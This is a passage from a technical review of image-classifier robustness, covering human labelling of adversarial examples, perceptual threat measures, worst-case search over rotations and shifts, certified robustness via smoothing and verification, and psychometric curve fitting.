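An excessively invariant model can score well on the MNIST test set because the set contains few difficult cases. Its digits are centred and upright, and simple properties predict the class better than in handwriting generally. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and small perturbations barely change it. Adding small rotations and shifts during training makes such clues less useful. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

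### People's accuracy on attacked photographs

The MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the same problem need not arise on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. They also replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, using a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm was invisible.

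Bartoldson and colleagues made the most direct measurement at 8/255. An attack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three people labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the originals. On average, they did 25% worse on the attacked versions. If they had labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

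This figure is an estimate, and all three people belonged to the research team. The attack was aimed at the model, so the figure isn't a worst-case accuracy for people. An attack that could search for each person's own weaknesses might lower their accuracy further.

The researchers then used answers from the three people and the language model GPT-4 to decide which images no longer showed their original class. They kept an image if two of the four got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. They rejected the other 727 images, about 7% of the test set, as invalid. In 39% of these, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong answer, so the attack had apparently drawn a recognisable object of another class. Others showed nothing clear.

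Removing the invalid images raised the model's worst-case accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but most of its failures remained. The removal would have to be repeated for each new model, because attacking a different model produces different images.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reported that perturbations made to fool several vision models also influence people when they have little time to look.

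### Limits set by human judgement

The most obvious remedy is to test how large a transformation can be before people stop recognising the object. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) did this in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* with about 2,000 participants, who had to recognise cars under eight transformations, including defocus blur, frost and changes in brightness.

They measured the magnitude of a transformation by its effect on image quality rather than by its settings. The same setting can affect two photographs in opposite ways: extra brightness makes objects easier to see in a dark photograph but harder to see in a bright one. Their magnitude is based on VIF, an existing measure of image quality, which is 1 when the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as the image gets worse. The magnitude is 1 − VIF, or zero if the change is invisible or improves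 the image. For frost, people tolerated a magnitude of up to 0.84, so the requirement is that a classifier's accuracy on frosted photographs within that limit should be no lower than on the originals.

This bases the limit on evidence, but only for one task. Frost that leaves a car recognisable may hide the badge that identifies its make, so a longer list of classes needs a new experiment. VIF is also designed for changes that resemble local fading and noise, so it suits blur but not rotation, translation or scaling. None of those three geometric changes was among the eight transformations.

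### Learned distances

Researchers can use a learned perceptual distance without running a new experiment for each transformation. DreamSim, for example, is a neural network that researchers adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. But images that look alike can belong to different classes, as the two terriers do, and two photographs of the same breed can look very different.

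The learned distance is also a security risk because it is itself a neural network. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) point out in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that an attacker could fool both the classifier and the distance at once, which would undermine any guarantee based on that distance.

### Projected Displacement

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, proposed a measure based on the labelled training images. They call a direction unsafe if moving an image far enough along it changes the true class. To find such directions for an image x, they pick 50 varied training images from every other class and draw a line from x to each. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this gives 999 × 50 = 49,950 unsafe directions.

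The threat of a perturbation δ depends on how far it moves x along these lines:

threat(x, δ) = max over z of { max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖z − x‖) }, with u = (z − x)/‖z − x‖

Here z is one of the chosen training images, ‖·‖ is the ℓ2 norm, and ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves x in the direction of z. Suppose z is 40 away from x. A perturbation with a norm of 30 that points straight at z has a threat of 30/20 = 1.5. A perturbation with the same norm that points mostly sideways, and moves x only 5 in the direction of z, has a threat of 5/20 = 0.25, unless it moves x further towards some other image. The factor of ½ is a rule of thumb. An exact measure would use the distance at which the true class changes, which nobody knows.

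For the ImageNet test, the researchers applied 30 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, fog and compression, to 5,000 photographs at five levels of severity, and counted all of it as safe. Each unsafe perturbation was the difference between two photographs from different classes, so adding it to the first produces the second. No ℓ∞ limit could separate the two groups, because much of the safe damage was as large as the unsafe perturbations. A Projected Displacement limit of 1 allowed most of the safe damage and excluded the typical unsafe perturbation. DreamSim separated them about as well, but it requires a large pretrained network.

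Four perturbations of a photograph of a rose hip had the same ℓ∞ norm, 240/255, but different threats. The threat was highest, at 3.16, for the perturbation that changed the class, compared with 1.30 for motion blur, 0.82 for noise and 0.38 for a change of colour saturation. But a limit of 1 would also exclude the motion blur, even though the fruit was still recognisable.

The test was also easy, because replacing one photograph with another is a drastic change. The hard cases are near the boundary between classes, such as a blur that hides a terrier's ears. Nobody checked with human labellers that the damage treated as safe preserved the class, and some of the severe weather effects removed most of the picture. The test did not include rotation, translation or scaling.

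A variant of the measure assigns a higher threat to movement towards a similar class. A model therefore has to keep the label "English foxhound" for longer when the image is turning into a fire engine than when it is turning into an Irish wolfhound. Using this variant hardly changed the accuracy of six models from RobustBench.

Limiting the threat with the basic measure changed the order of the six models. At an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, XCiT-L12 had the lowest worst-case accuracy, at 4%. When Muthukumar and colleagues also limited the threat, its accuracy rose to 17%, above the 13% of a model that had previously been ahead of it. Part of the rise may come from a weaker attack, because they ran an ordinary attack and then moved its results inside the new limit. An attack designed for that limit could find more errors.

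### Images that only the model can label

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2022) reversed the usual attack by looking for large perturbations that leave a model's correct answer unchanged but make the image unrecognisable to people. The method repeatedly adjusts the image so that the model stays confident in the original label, while keeping the ℓ2 distance from the original image above a minimum.

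The 2022 work assumed that people would fail on these images. Borji (2026) tested this in a second paper called *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, but only in a pilot with five participants and 260 judgements. On CIFAR-10, people recognised 85% of the unaltered images, 63% at a minimum distance of 5, 37% at 8, and 8% at 16. At 16, where there were 12 judgements, they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The model's accuracy was 100% throughout because only images it classified correctly were included, so only the human figures are findings.

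Random noise of the same size reduced people's accuracy to 5%, so the size of the perturbation may be enough to explain why they failed. Unusually, the model did not fail too. The attack still succeeded every time on an adversarially trained model with a worst-case accuracy of 45% against ordinary small perturbations.

Whether these images show excess invariance depends on the label the oracle gives them. Tramèr and colleagues require the altered image to have a new label, and most of these have none. The usual scoring keeps the original label, so a robustness curve that continues past the point of human recognition can wrongly credit a model for naming objects that people can no longer see.

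### The case for certifying norm-bounded robustness

Mangal and colleagues accept that a norm cannot capture similarity of meaning, but argue that norm-bounded robustness is still worth proving. They see it as a minimum requirement where security matters, since a model that fails under tiny pixel changes is unsafe whatever else it can withstand. The proof methods also carry over to other perturbations. The rotated versions of an image do not form a norm ball, but the angle is a single number, and a proof can cover an interval of angles much as it covers a range of pixel values. Mangal and colleagues also consider a limited property that a computer can check more useful than a broader one that it cannot.

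They also proved that certified accuracy, the share of images on which a model is both correct and provably robust, is a lower bound on its accuracy against any attacker who stays within the budget. The proof assumes that the true label is constant throughout each ball and that images of different classes are at least 2ε apart. The handmade MNIST digits violate the first assumption at a budget of 0.4, and some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images appear to violate it at 8/255. The guarantee holds at budgets small enough to satisfy both assumptions. However, training for robustness at small budgets can increase excess invariance at larger ones, so a certified model still needs a separate test with images whose class has changed.

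## How is the worst rotation or shift found, and can accuracy be guaranteed?

To measure worst-case accuracy for rotation and shift together, the evaluator has to search over combinations of angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift. There are infinitely many combinations, so the evaluator has to choose which ones to try. Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of choosing, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 24 pixels on ImageNet.

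### Gradient steps, random draws and a grid

The gradient search starts from a random angle and two random shifts. At each of 200 steps, it calculates how a slight change to the angle or either shift would affect the loss, a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label. It then moves all three values a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. Each step requires access to the network's weights.

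Random search draws k settings at random and keeps the one on which the classifier does worst. It needs only the classifier's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10 and called this search worst-of-10.

The grid search tries five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which gives 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of every image. On CIFAR-10, the angles are every second degree from −30° to 30°, and the shifts are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 pixels. The image fails if the classifier mislabels any of the 775 versions. A grid is practical here because there are only three parameters. Trying five values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would take 5^3,072 versions.

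The table gives the accuracy of models with standard training.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

These results date from 2017, and the models were a small network for MNIST and two versions of ResNet, a design from 2015. The percentages do not describe current classifiers, but the comparison between the searches is still useful. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random setting, while trying ten random settings lowered it far more.

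The random draws also show that some images are much easier to misclassify than others. On CIFAR-10, 20% of images were classified correctly at all ten random settings, whereas only 0.61¹⁰, or 0.7%, would have been if every image had the same 61% chance at each setting.

Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. On CIFAR-10, a grid of rotations alone reduced accuracy to 24.7%, and a grid of shifts alone reduced it to 66.2%. Many images therefore failed only when a rotation and a shift were combined.

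### Why gradient search fails

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the horizontal shift for a few images. The surface has many separate peaks, most too low to cause an error. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stays there. On MNIST there are fewer peaks, but there are large flat regions where the gradient gives the search little direction. The angles that cause errors are also scattered, so a classifier may mislabel an image at one angle, label it correctly a few degrees further on, and then mislabel it again.

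Gradient search works much better for norm-bounded perturbations, where earlier work found that searches from different starting points reach similarly high losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that it does worse on rotations and shifts because they have so few parameters. A search over 3,072 pixel values that stalls in one direction can usually continue in another, but a search over three numbers has few other directions to try.

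The grid can also miss these scattered errors. A range of bad angles narrower than 2° can fall between two grid points, and on ImageNet the tested shifts are 12 pixels apart. Adding grid points can lower the measured accuracy but not raise it, so the true worst-case accuracy is probably below 31.4%.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, replaced the fixed grid with one that becomes finer where errors seem likely. Their program, GeoRobust, treats the permitted rotations, shifts and scale factors as a box and tests the setting at its centre. It measures the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so a negative margin means an error. It then cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and tests the centre of each new box. When choosing which boxes to cut next, it favours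 those with a low margin at the centre, but also large ones, because they may contain untested settings with a low margin.

With enough steps, GeoRobust is guaranteed to get as close as desired to the worst setting, provided there is a limit to how fast the network's output can change. For a ResNet-50 on an ImageNet photograph, it found the worst setting in seconds on average. If it stops early, it can estimate how low the margin could be between the tested settings, but this estimate relies on the steepest change seen so far, and the network may change faster elsewhere.

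Wang and colleagues tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with GeoRobust and found that networks with more parameters were generally more robust. Adding layers helped more than making each layer wider.

### Cropping, filling and training on pixel changes

Rotating or shifting an image cuts off some of its content, but this lost content is not the main cause of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and training new models on these padded images. Grid search still found rotations and shifts that reduced accuracy from 91.8% to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.6% to 15.4% on ImageNet. Lost content does matter for shifts on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under shifts alone was 83% with the canvas and 66% without it. On ImageNet, accuracy under shifts alone was lower with the canvas, at 28% compared with 60% without it.

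Accuracy also depends on how the program fills the empty corners. A CIFAR-10 model trained on randomly transformed images with black corners had a grid accuracy of 60% when tested with black corners and 41% when tested with mirrored ones. A model trained with mirrored corners scored 54% on mirrored corners and 41% on black ones. Some of the robustness these models learned was specific to the filling used in training.

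Training against norm-bounded perturbations did not help. An MNIST model trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations had a grid accuracy of 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for the standard model. The difference came from shifts. Under shifts alone, the ℓ∞-trained model scored 34% and the standard model 90%, while the two were about equal under rotations alone. On CIFAR-10 both models failed almost completely, with the ℓ∞-trained model scoring 6.0% and the standard one 2.8%.

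### Training on the worst of ten, and voting

The obvious remedy is to rotate and shift the training images at random. Engstrom and colleagues went further: each time they used a training image, they drew ten random combinations of rotation and shift and trained on the one with the highest loss. This worst-of-ten method made training about six times slower.

They also tried voting, in which the classifier labels several copies of the image it receives, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5%, and gives the most common label. Voting requires no new training. The table shows the accuracy under grid search.

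| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |
| Random transformations in training | 95.8% | 58.9% | 32.9% |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.3% | 69.2% | 52.8% |
| Best worst-of-10 model with voting | 98.5% | 81.5% | 56.5% |

Training on random transformations solved most of the problem on MNIST but hardly helped on ImageNet, where it also lowered clean accuracy from 76% to 66%. Worst-of-10 training kept clean accuracy at 76% and raised grid accuracy by 21 points.

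Voting helps mainly when the model has already learned to handle rotations. It lowered the standard MNIST model's grid accuracy from 26% to 19%. If an attacker has already turned the image by 30°, some of the votes are on versions turned by up to 45°. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the best results with voting came from models trained on a wider range, with rotations of up to 40°.

### One-pixel shifts in larger models

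Training on far more data does not remove such errors. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the latter trained on two billion image-caption pairs. They used the realistic shifts described earlier, in which a window moves across a larger photograph, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs whose object stays completely visible at every window position. The worst one-pixel shift changed OpenCLIP's label for 14.6% of the photographs, slightly more than the 13.6% for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet.

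They also measured changes in the representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image before choosing a label. Other programs often use this list directly, for example to search for similar pictures. As with AFC, they checked whether a shift changed which of about 1,300 other photographs of the same class had the closest representation.

| Worst shift of up to | DINOv2: label changes | DINOv2: closest photograph changes | OpenCLIP: label changes | OpenCLIP: closest photograph changes |
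|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 6.5% | 37.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| 3 pixels | 11.5% | 59.3% | 25.4% | 64.7% |
| 9 pixels | 15.8% | 73.1% | 34.7% | 77.8% |

The closest photograph is a very sensitive measure. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, two may be almost equally close to the test image, and a tiny change in the representation can swap them. So the 37.6% doesn't mean that DINOv2 got the content of more than a third of the photographs wrong. A random one-pixel shift changed the closest photograph for only 15.2% of images.

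Shifman and Weiss also proposed a remedy that needs no training. A program scores every 140 by 140 square in the 224 by 224 image with a fixed formula, and the network sees only the highest-scoring square. The formula does not need to find the object. If the image moves by one pixel, it still contains almost all the same squares, so the same square usually scores highest and the network receives exactly the same pixels.

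The number of squares gives a guarantee about how often the answer stays the same, but not about how often it is right. Across all shifts of up to one pixel, 87 × 87 different squares appear in at least one version of the image, and 83 × 83 of them appear in every version. If the winning square is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that it appears in every version is (83/87)², or 91%. This falls to 42% for shifts of up to 9 pixels. In practice, DINOv2 kept its label under the worst one-pixel shift for almost 99% of photographs, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to about 82.5%.

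More recent tests cover language models that answer questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, shifted pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, in steps of four. At least one of these shifts changed the answer for 19% of pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, both of which stronger models have since replaced. A 30° rotation in one direction or the other changed the answer for 15% of pictures with GPT-4o and 16% with Gemini.

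These percentages are not error rates for image classification. The tests used cyclic shifts, which no camera produces, and a rotation can change the correct answer to a question such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Many of the changed answers probably come from questions on which the model was already unsure. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 8% of individual trials whether Rosenfeld and colleagues shifted, rotated, shrank or padded the picture. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 79% of all questions, but on 88% of those where no change to the picture altered its answer.

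Larger models also seem to be more robust. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) found that, within the same model family, larger models gave more stable answers when an object's position, orientation or other basic features changed.

### Upper and lower bounds

A classifier that labels an image correctly at 775 tested settings might still get it wrong at an untested one, so a search gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound, because the classifier may also be correct at every setting on some images that lack a proof.

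For whole-pixel shifts, the two bounds can be equal, because there are only 49 ways to shift an image by up to 3 pixels in each direction and a program can try them all. Angles and blur widths vary continuously, so a guarantee for them needs a different kind of argument.

### How smoothing certifies blur

Li and colleagues developed transformation-specific smoothing, or TSS, which builds a new classifier around an existing network. To certify robustness to blur, the new classifier blurs its input by many random amounts, runs the network on each result, and gives the label with the most support.

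If an attacker has already blurred the image with a Gaussian of squared width α, the attack adds α to each of the random blur amounts, because the squared widths of Gaussian blurs add. The network then receives the same picture at a somewhat stronger mix of blurs, most of which was already present without the attack.

The size of the overlap determines how large α can be. Suppose the random squared widths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, in which small blurs are common and large ones rare. A share e^(−α/m) of the original draws is larger than α. Because the distribution is exponential, these larger draws are distributed exactly like the blurs of the attacked image.

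Now let p be the share of draws on which the network is right when there is no attack. In the worst case, all of its errors, a share 1 − p, fall among the draws larger than α. The share of errors on the attacked image is then at most (1 − p)e^(α/m). The correct label still wins if this is less than one half, which gives

α < m × ln( 1 / (2(1 − p)) )

With m = 10 and p = 0.99, the limit on the squared blur width is 10 × ln 50, or about 39, so no blur of up to 6 pixels can change the label. If the network is right on only 90% of the draws, the limit falls to about 16, or a blur of 4 pixels.

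Nobody can compute p exactly, so the program estimates it from 100,000 random draws and uses a cautious lower value. This leaves a 0.1% chance that the guarantee for an image is wrong. The guarantee applies only to the new classifier with its random blurring, not to the original network.

### Why rotation is harder to certify

The blur argument depends on two successive blurs being equal to a single larger one. Rotations of a pixel image do not combine exactly, because each one interpolates the pixels again. An attacker's rotation therefore adds interpolation as well as changing the mix of angles in the network's input.

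TSS avoids this problem by using random pixel noise instead of random rotations. It rotates the image to many closely spaced angles, 556 of them in the CIFAR-10 experiments. At each angle, smoothing with pixel noise guarantees the label for every image within some ℓ2 distance R of the rotated image. If every image rotated by an angle in between is closer than R to one of these 556 images, the guarantees cover the whole range of angles.

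The program still has to prove that the gaps are small enough. It measures the distance at 200 points within each gap and adds a margin for changes between those points. The margin comes from a limit on how much the distance can change per degree, which the program calculates from the pixel values along each pixel's path. To avoid sudden changes at the corners, it also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the image.

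The table gives the ImageNet results for 500 test images. It pairs each certified accuracy with an upper bound from an attack on the TSS classifier. The last column gives an ordinary network's accuracy under attack.

| Transformation | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Ordinary network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur up to 6 pixels | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Shift up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
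| Rotation up to 30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling up to 30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For blur, the bounds on the TSS classifier's worst-case accuracy are only one point apart, so that accuracy is known almost exactly. The gap is wider for rotation and scaling. TSS also made the classifier much more robust to blur, but under attack it did about as well as the ordinary network for rotation and clearly worse for scaling. Li and colleagues attribute the rotation and scaling results to the loss of clean accuracy caused by smoothing. In these two cases, the user gains the guarantee, which takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds to compute per ImageNet photograph.

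Even so, the rotation result improved on the earlier smoothing method of Fischer and colleagues, which had reached 16% on ImageNet, and only against randomly chosen rotations.

### Later certificates

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, certified 39% of ImageNet images and 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°. TSS had certified 70.6% on CIFAR-10 for the same range, but the two guarantees cover different things, and Alfarra and colleagues say the results are not directly comparable. DeformRS adds the attacker's angle to the random smoothing angle before interpolating, so it interpolates the image only once. This avoids the problem that TSS has to solve, but the guarantee does not strictly cover an image file that someone has already rotated.

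*GSmooth* (2022) extended smoothing to transformations that earlier methods could not certify, including defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation. Its certified accuracy for rotation and scaling was slightly lower than TSS's.

Smoothing always leaves a small chance of error, which may be unacceptable in an aircraft. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) aim to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method, Super-DeepG, is deterministic. Each pixel's brightness traces a curve as the angle changes. Super-DeepG computes the brightness at a few angles and draws one straight line below these points and another above them.

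The real curve might cross a line between the points the program checks, so the program moves the lines apart by a safe margin. For example, it might check the brightness at the middle of every 0.1° step, when the gap between curve and line cannot change by more than 0.2 per degree. Every angle in a step is within 0.05° of the middle, so the gap can shrink by at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 from its value there, and a margin of 0.01 is enough.

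A separate program then considers every image whose pixels all lie between their lines, and calculates the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible scores of the others. If the correct class always scores highest, the classifier is right at every angle. The set also contains many images that no rotation could produce, so the proof can fail even when the classifier is right at every angle. Dividing the range into smaller intervals makes the lines fit more closely. On MNIST with rotations of up to 30°, the method certified 86% of images with 6° intervals and 98% with 1° intervals, matching the clean accuracy.

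Cohen and colleagues mainly improved the speed. Their program, Super-DeepG, took 0.4 seconds per MNIST image to reach 98%, while the older DeepG took 211 seconds. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, Super-DeepG certified 65% of images for a network with a clean accuracy of 74%. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it certified 18% for rotations of up to 5°. Each figure is based on only 100 test images, and the networks were much smaller than those that smoothing can handle.

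Others have tightened the bounds or extended them to new transformations. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used bounds made of several line segments, which follow the curve more closely, and settled up to 32% more cases than earlier methods. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies linear bounds to changes in the camera's viewpoint, which the usual flat rotations and shifts cannot represent.

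### How typical is an adversarial example?

A search may find an error that would almost never occur by chance. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, studied this for norm-bounded perturbations. He gave a ResNet-50 up to 700,000 random perturbations of each image and counted the image as a failure if any of them caused an error. When the limit on perturbation size was small, random perturbations still produced far fewer failures than an attack with the same limit. The failure rates became similar only when the limit was large.

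He then tested perturbations between random noise and a successful attack. He scaled the attack's direction to length 1, multiplied it by a number κ, added random noise to every pixel value, and rescaled the result to the size of the original attack. With κ = 0 the perturbation is purely random, and as κ grows it approaches the attack. The share of these perturbations that cause an error shows whether the attack lies in a broad region of errors or an isolated one.

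Rossolini chose κ = D^(1/4) as a reference point, where D is the number of values in the image. For ImageNet, D is 150,528 and κ is about 20. The noise has an ℓ2 length of about √D, or 388, so the attack direction makes up only a small part of the perturbation. A typical perturbation is at about 87° to the attack, compared with about 90° for a purely random one.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, PGD, a 20-step gradient attack, fooled the ResNet-50 on every image, but only 3.1% of perturbations around its direction caused an error at the reference point. FGSM, a simpler, single-step attack, fooled the network on 91% of images, and 14.4% of perturbations around its direction caused an error. PGD was therefore a poorer guide to random errors than FGSM, although it was the stronger attack. Rossolini designed another attack to find broad regions of errors, and 17.8% of perturbations around its direction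 caused an error. The network already had low confidence on most of the images most at risk from nearly random perturbations.

Rossolini did not test rotations or shifts, but Engstrom and colleagues' results suggest that errors from these are much easier to find by chance. Trying ten random settings was enough to reduce ImageNet accuracy from 76% to 48%. Most images failed at only a small share of the 775 grid points, but about 10% of the MNIST digits that the standard model had labelled correctly failed at at least a fifth of them.

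## How is accuracy plotted and fitted as a psychometric function?

Each accuracy in the last section describes a single range of perturbations, such as rotations of up to 30°. Measuring accuracy at several magnitudes, such as blur widths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels, gives the points of a robustness curve. The experimenter can then fit a smooth curve to the points, read off its threshold and slope, and estimate how much these would vary if the experiment were repeated with other images. Fitting evens out chance variation and reduces the curve to a few numbers, but it assumes that the curve has a particular shape.

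### The formula

For people, performance usually rises with the strength of the stimulus. Wichmann and Hill (2001) describe it as ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x; α, β), where F is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. A classifier's accuracy falls as the perturbation x grows, so 1 − F replaces F:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)(1 − F(x; α, β))

Accuracy falls from about 1 − λ when x is very small (F close to 0) to about the guess rate γ when x is very large (F close to 1), where λ is the lapse rate. The factor 1 − γ − λ is the height of this drop, and the parameters α and β determine where it happens and how steep it is.

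Two common choices for F are:

Logistic: F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − α)/β))

Weibull: F(x) = 1 − exp(−(x/α)^β)

The parameters α and β have different meanings in the logistic and Weibull functions. In the logistic function, α is the threshold, the magnitude at which accuracy is halfway down the drop, and a larger β makes the drop gentler. In the Weibull function, accuracy has fallen 63% of the way at x = α, and a larger β makes the drop steeper. The Weibull function's halfway point is at α(ln 2)^(1/β), which is 8.85 for α = 10 and β = 3, the values Wichmann and Hill used in their simulations. A published α is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also names the function.

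### An example with blur

Suppose a classifier has ten equally common classes, so γ = 0.10. Its lapse rate is 0.05, and a logistic function with α = 2.2 pixels and β = 0.5 pixels describes its accuracy under Gaussian blur:

ψ(x) = 0.10 + 0.85 / (1 + exp((x − 2.2)/0.5))

The table also shows a Weibull curve (α = 2.47, β = 3.17) with the same threshold and the same slope at that threshold. The last column gives the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 images, which is the typical size of the error due to chance.

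| Blur width σ, in pixels | Accuracy, logistic | Accuracy, Weibull | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.015 |
| 2.2 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.014 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.010 |

At zero blur, the logistic F is slightly above zero and the Weibull F is exactly zero, so the logistic curve starts at 0.94 instead of 0.95.

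An accuracy of p measured on n images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At the threshold, this is √(0.525 × 0.475/1,000), or about 0.016. The logistic curve falls by 0.85/(4 × 0.5) = 0.425 per pixel at that point. If the other parameters are known, an error of 0.016 in accuracy therefore moves the threshold by about 0.04 pixels.

The threshold here is the blur at which accuracy is 52.5%, halfway between 95% and 10%. Other conventions give different thresholds for the same curve. If the threshold were the blur at which accuracy falls to 80%, it would be 1.4 pixels. Nicholson (2020), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Deep Re-Identification Models*, set the threshold at half of the unperturbed accuracy. In this example, that is 47%, which gives a threshold of 2.3 pixels.

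### Maximum-likelihood fitting

The fitting program looks for the parameters that make the observed results most probable. Suppose a classifier labels 8 of 10 images correctly at some blur width. If the true accuracy is 80%, the probability of exactly 8 correct answers is 30%. If it is 60%, the probability is only 12%, so this result favours a curve that passes through 80%. The program combines the evidence from all the magnitudes by maximising the log-likelihood:

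Σᵢ nᵢ [ yᵢ log ψ(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ψ(xᵢ)) ]

Here nᵢ is the number of images at magnitude xᵢ, and yᵢ is the share that the classifier labels correctly.

Nicholson instead used least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the curve. This is simpler, but it gives a gap of two percentage points the same weight at every accuracy level. With 1,000 images, a gap of that size could easily be chance at an accuracy of 50%, where the standard error is 1.6 points, but is strong evidence that the curve is wrong at 98%, where the standard error is 0.4 points. Maximum likelihood accounts for this difference.

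### Lapses and clean errors

Maximum likelihood also has a weakness, which Wichmann and Hill illustrate with an imaginary observer who chooses between two answers at six stimulus strengths, with 50 trials at each. At the highest strength, the observer answers the first 49 trials correctly, then blinks on the last one and guesses wrong.

If the program fixes λ at 0, this one mistake almost halves the fitted slope, from 1.045 to 0.560. The original curve put the chance of an error at the highest strength below one in 100 trillion, so the program can only make the mistake less improbable by flattening the whole curve. If the program fits λ as well, it sets λ to 0.014 and the slope hardly changes, at 1.062.

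In simulations of observers who lapsed on up to 5% of trials, fixing the lapse rate λ at zero made the estimated slope up to 30% too low. Adding trials left the error about as large but made the result look more precise. Wichmann and Hill therefore recommend fitting λ but restricting it to between 0 and 0.06, because trained observers rarely lapse more often.

This range is too narrow for many classifiers. The ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues tested mislabelled 24% of unaltered photographs. If λ cannot exceed 0.06, the fitted curve must level off at 94% or higher for small perturbations, although the measured accuracy there is 76%. The experimenter can avoid this by allowing larger values of λ and testing many unaltered images.

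### Uncertainty in the threshold and slope

The standard error in the table applies to a single point. In a companion paper, Wichmann and Hill (2001) use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of the fitted threshold. A program treats the fitted curve as true, simulates the whole experiment from it, and fits a new curve to the simulated results. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the simulated thresholds gives an approximate 95% confidence interval. Wichmann and Hill also correct this interval for bias and skew.

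The fitted curve is only an estimate, and the interval might be wider if the true curve were slightly different. They therefore repeat the procedure from eight nearby pairs of α and β and report the widest of the nine intervals.

The width of the confidence interval depends heavily on where the experimenter places the test levels. Wichmann and Hill compared seven arrangements of six levels in a task with two possible answers. Two arrangements differed in only one level, which gave 75% correct answers in the first and 95% in the second. With 120 trials in total, the interval for the threshold was more than three times as wide in the first arrangement. Results near 100% vary little by chance, so they constrain the fitted curve tightly. Testing only near the threshold is therefore inefficient, even when the experimenter only wants to know the threshold.

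This matters for adaptive tests, which use the answers so far to choose the next stimulus, often close to the threshold. Kuss et al. (2005) advise against fitting a complete psychometric function to trials from such tests. A classifier can label thousands of images in minutes, so the experimenter can usually cover the whole range evenly.

In classifier experiments, the bootstrap should resample images instead of individual trials. Wichmann and Hill's version treats every trial as independent, but researchers often apply every blur width to the same images. If the sample contains many easy photographs, accuracy is too high at every width. Likewise, ten random rotations of each of 1,000 images are not 10,000 independent trials, because some images are easy at almost every angle. Each repetition of the bootstrap should therefore draw 1,000 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats,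 keep all the results for each image together, and fit a new curve.

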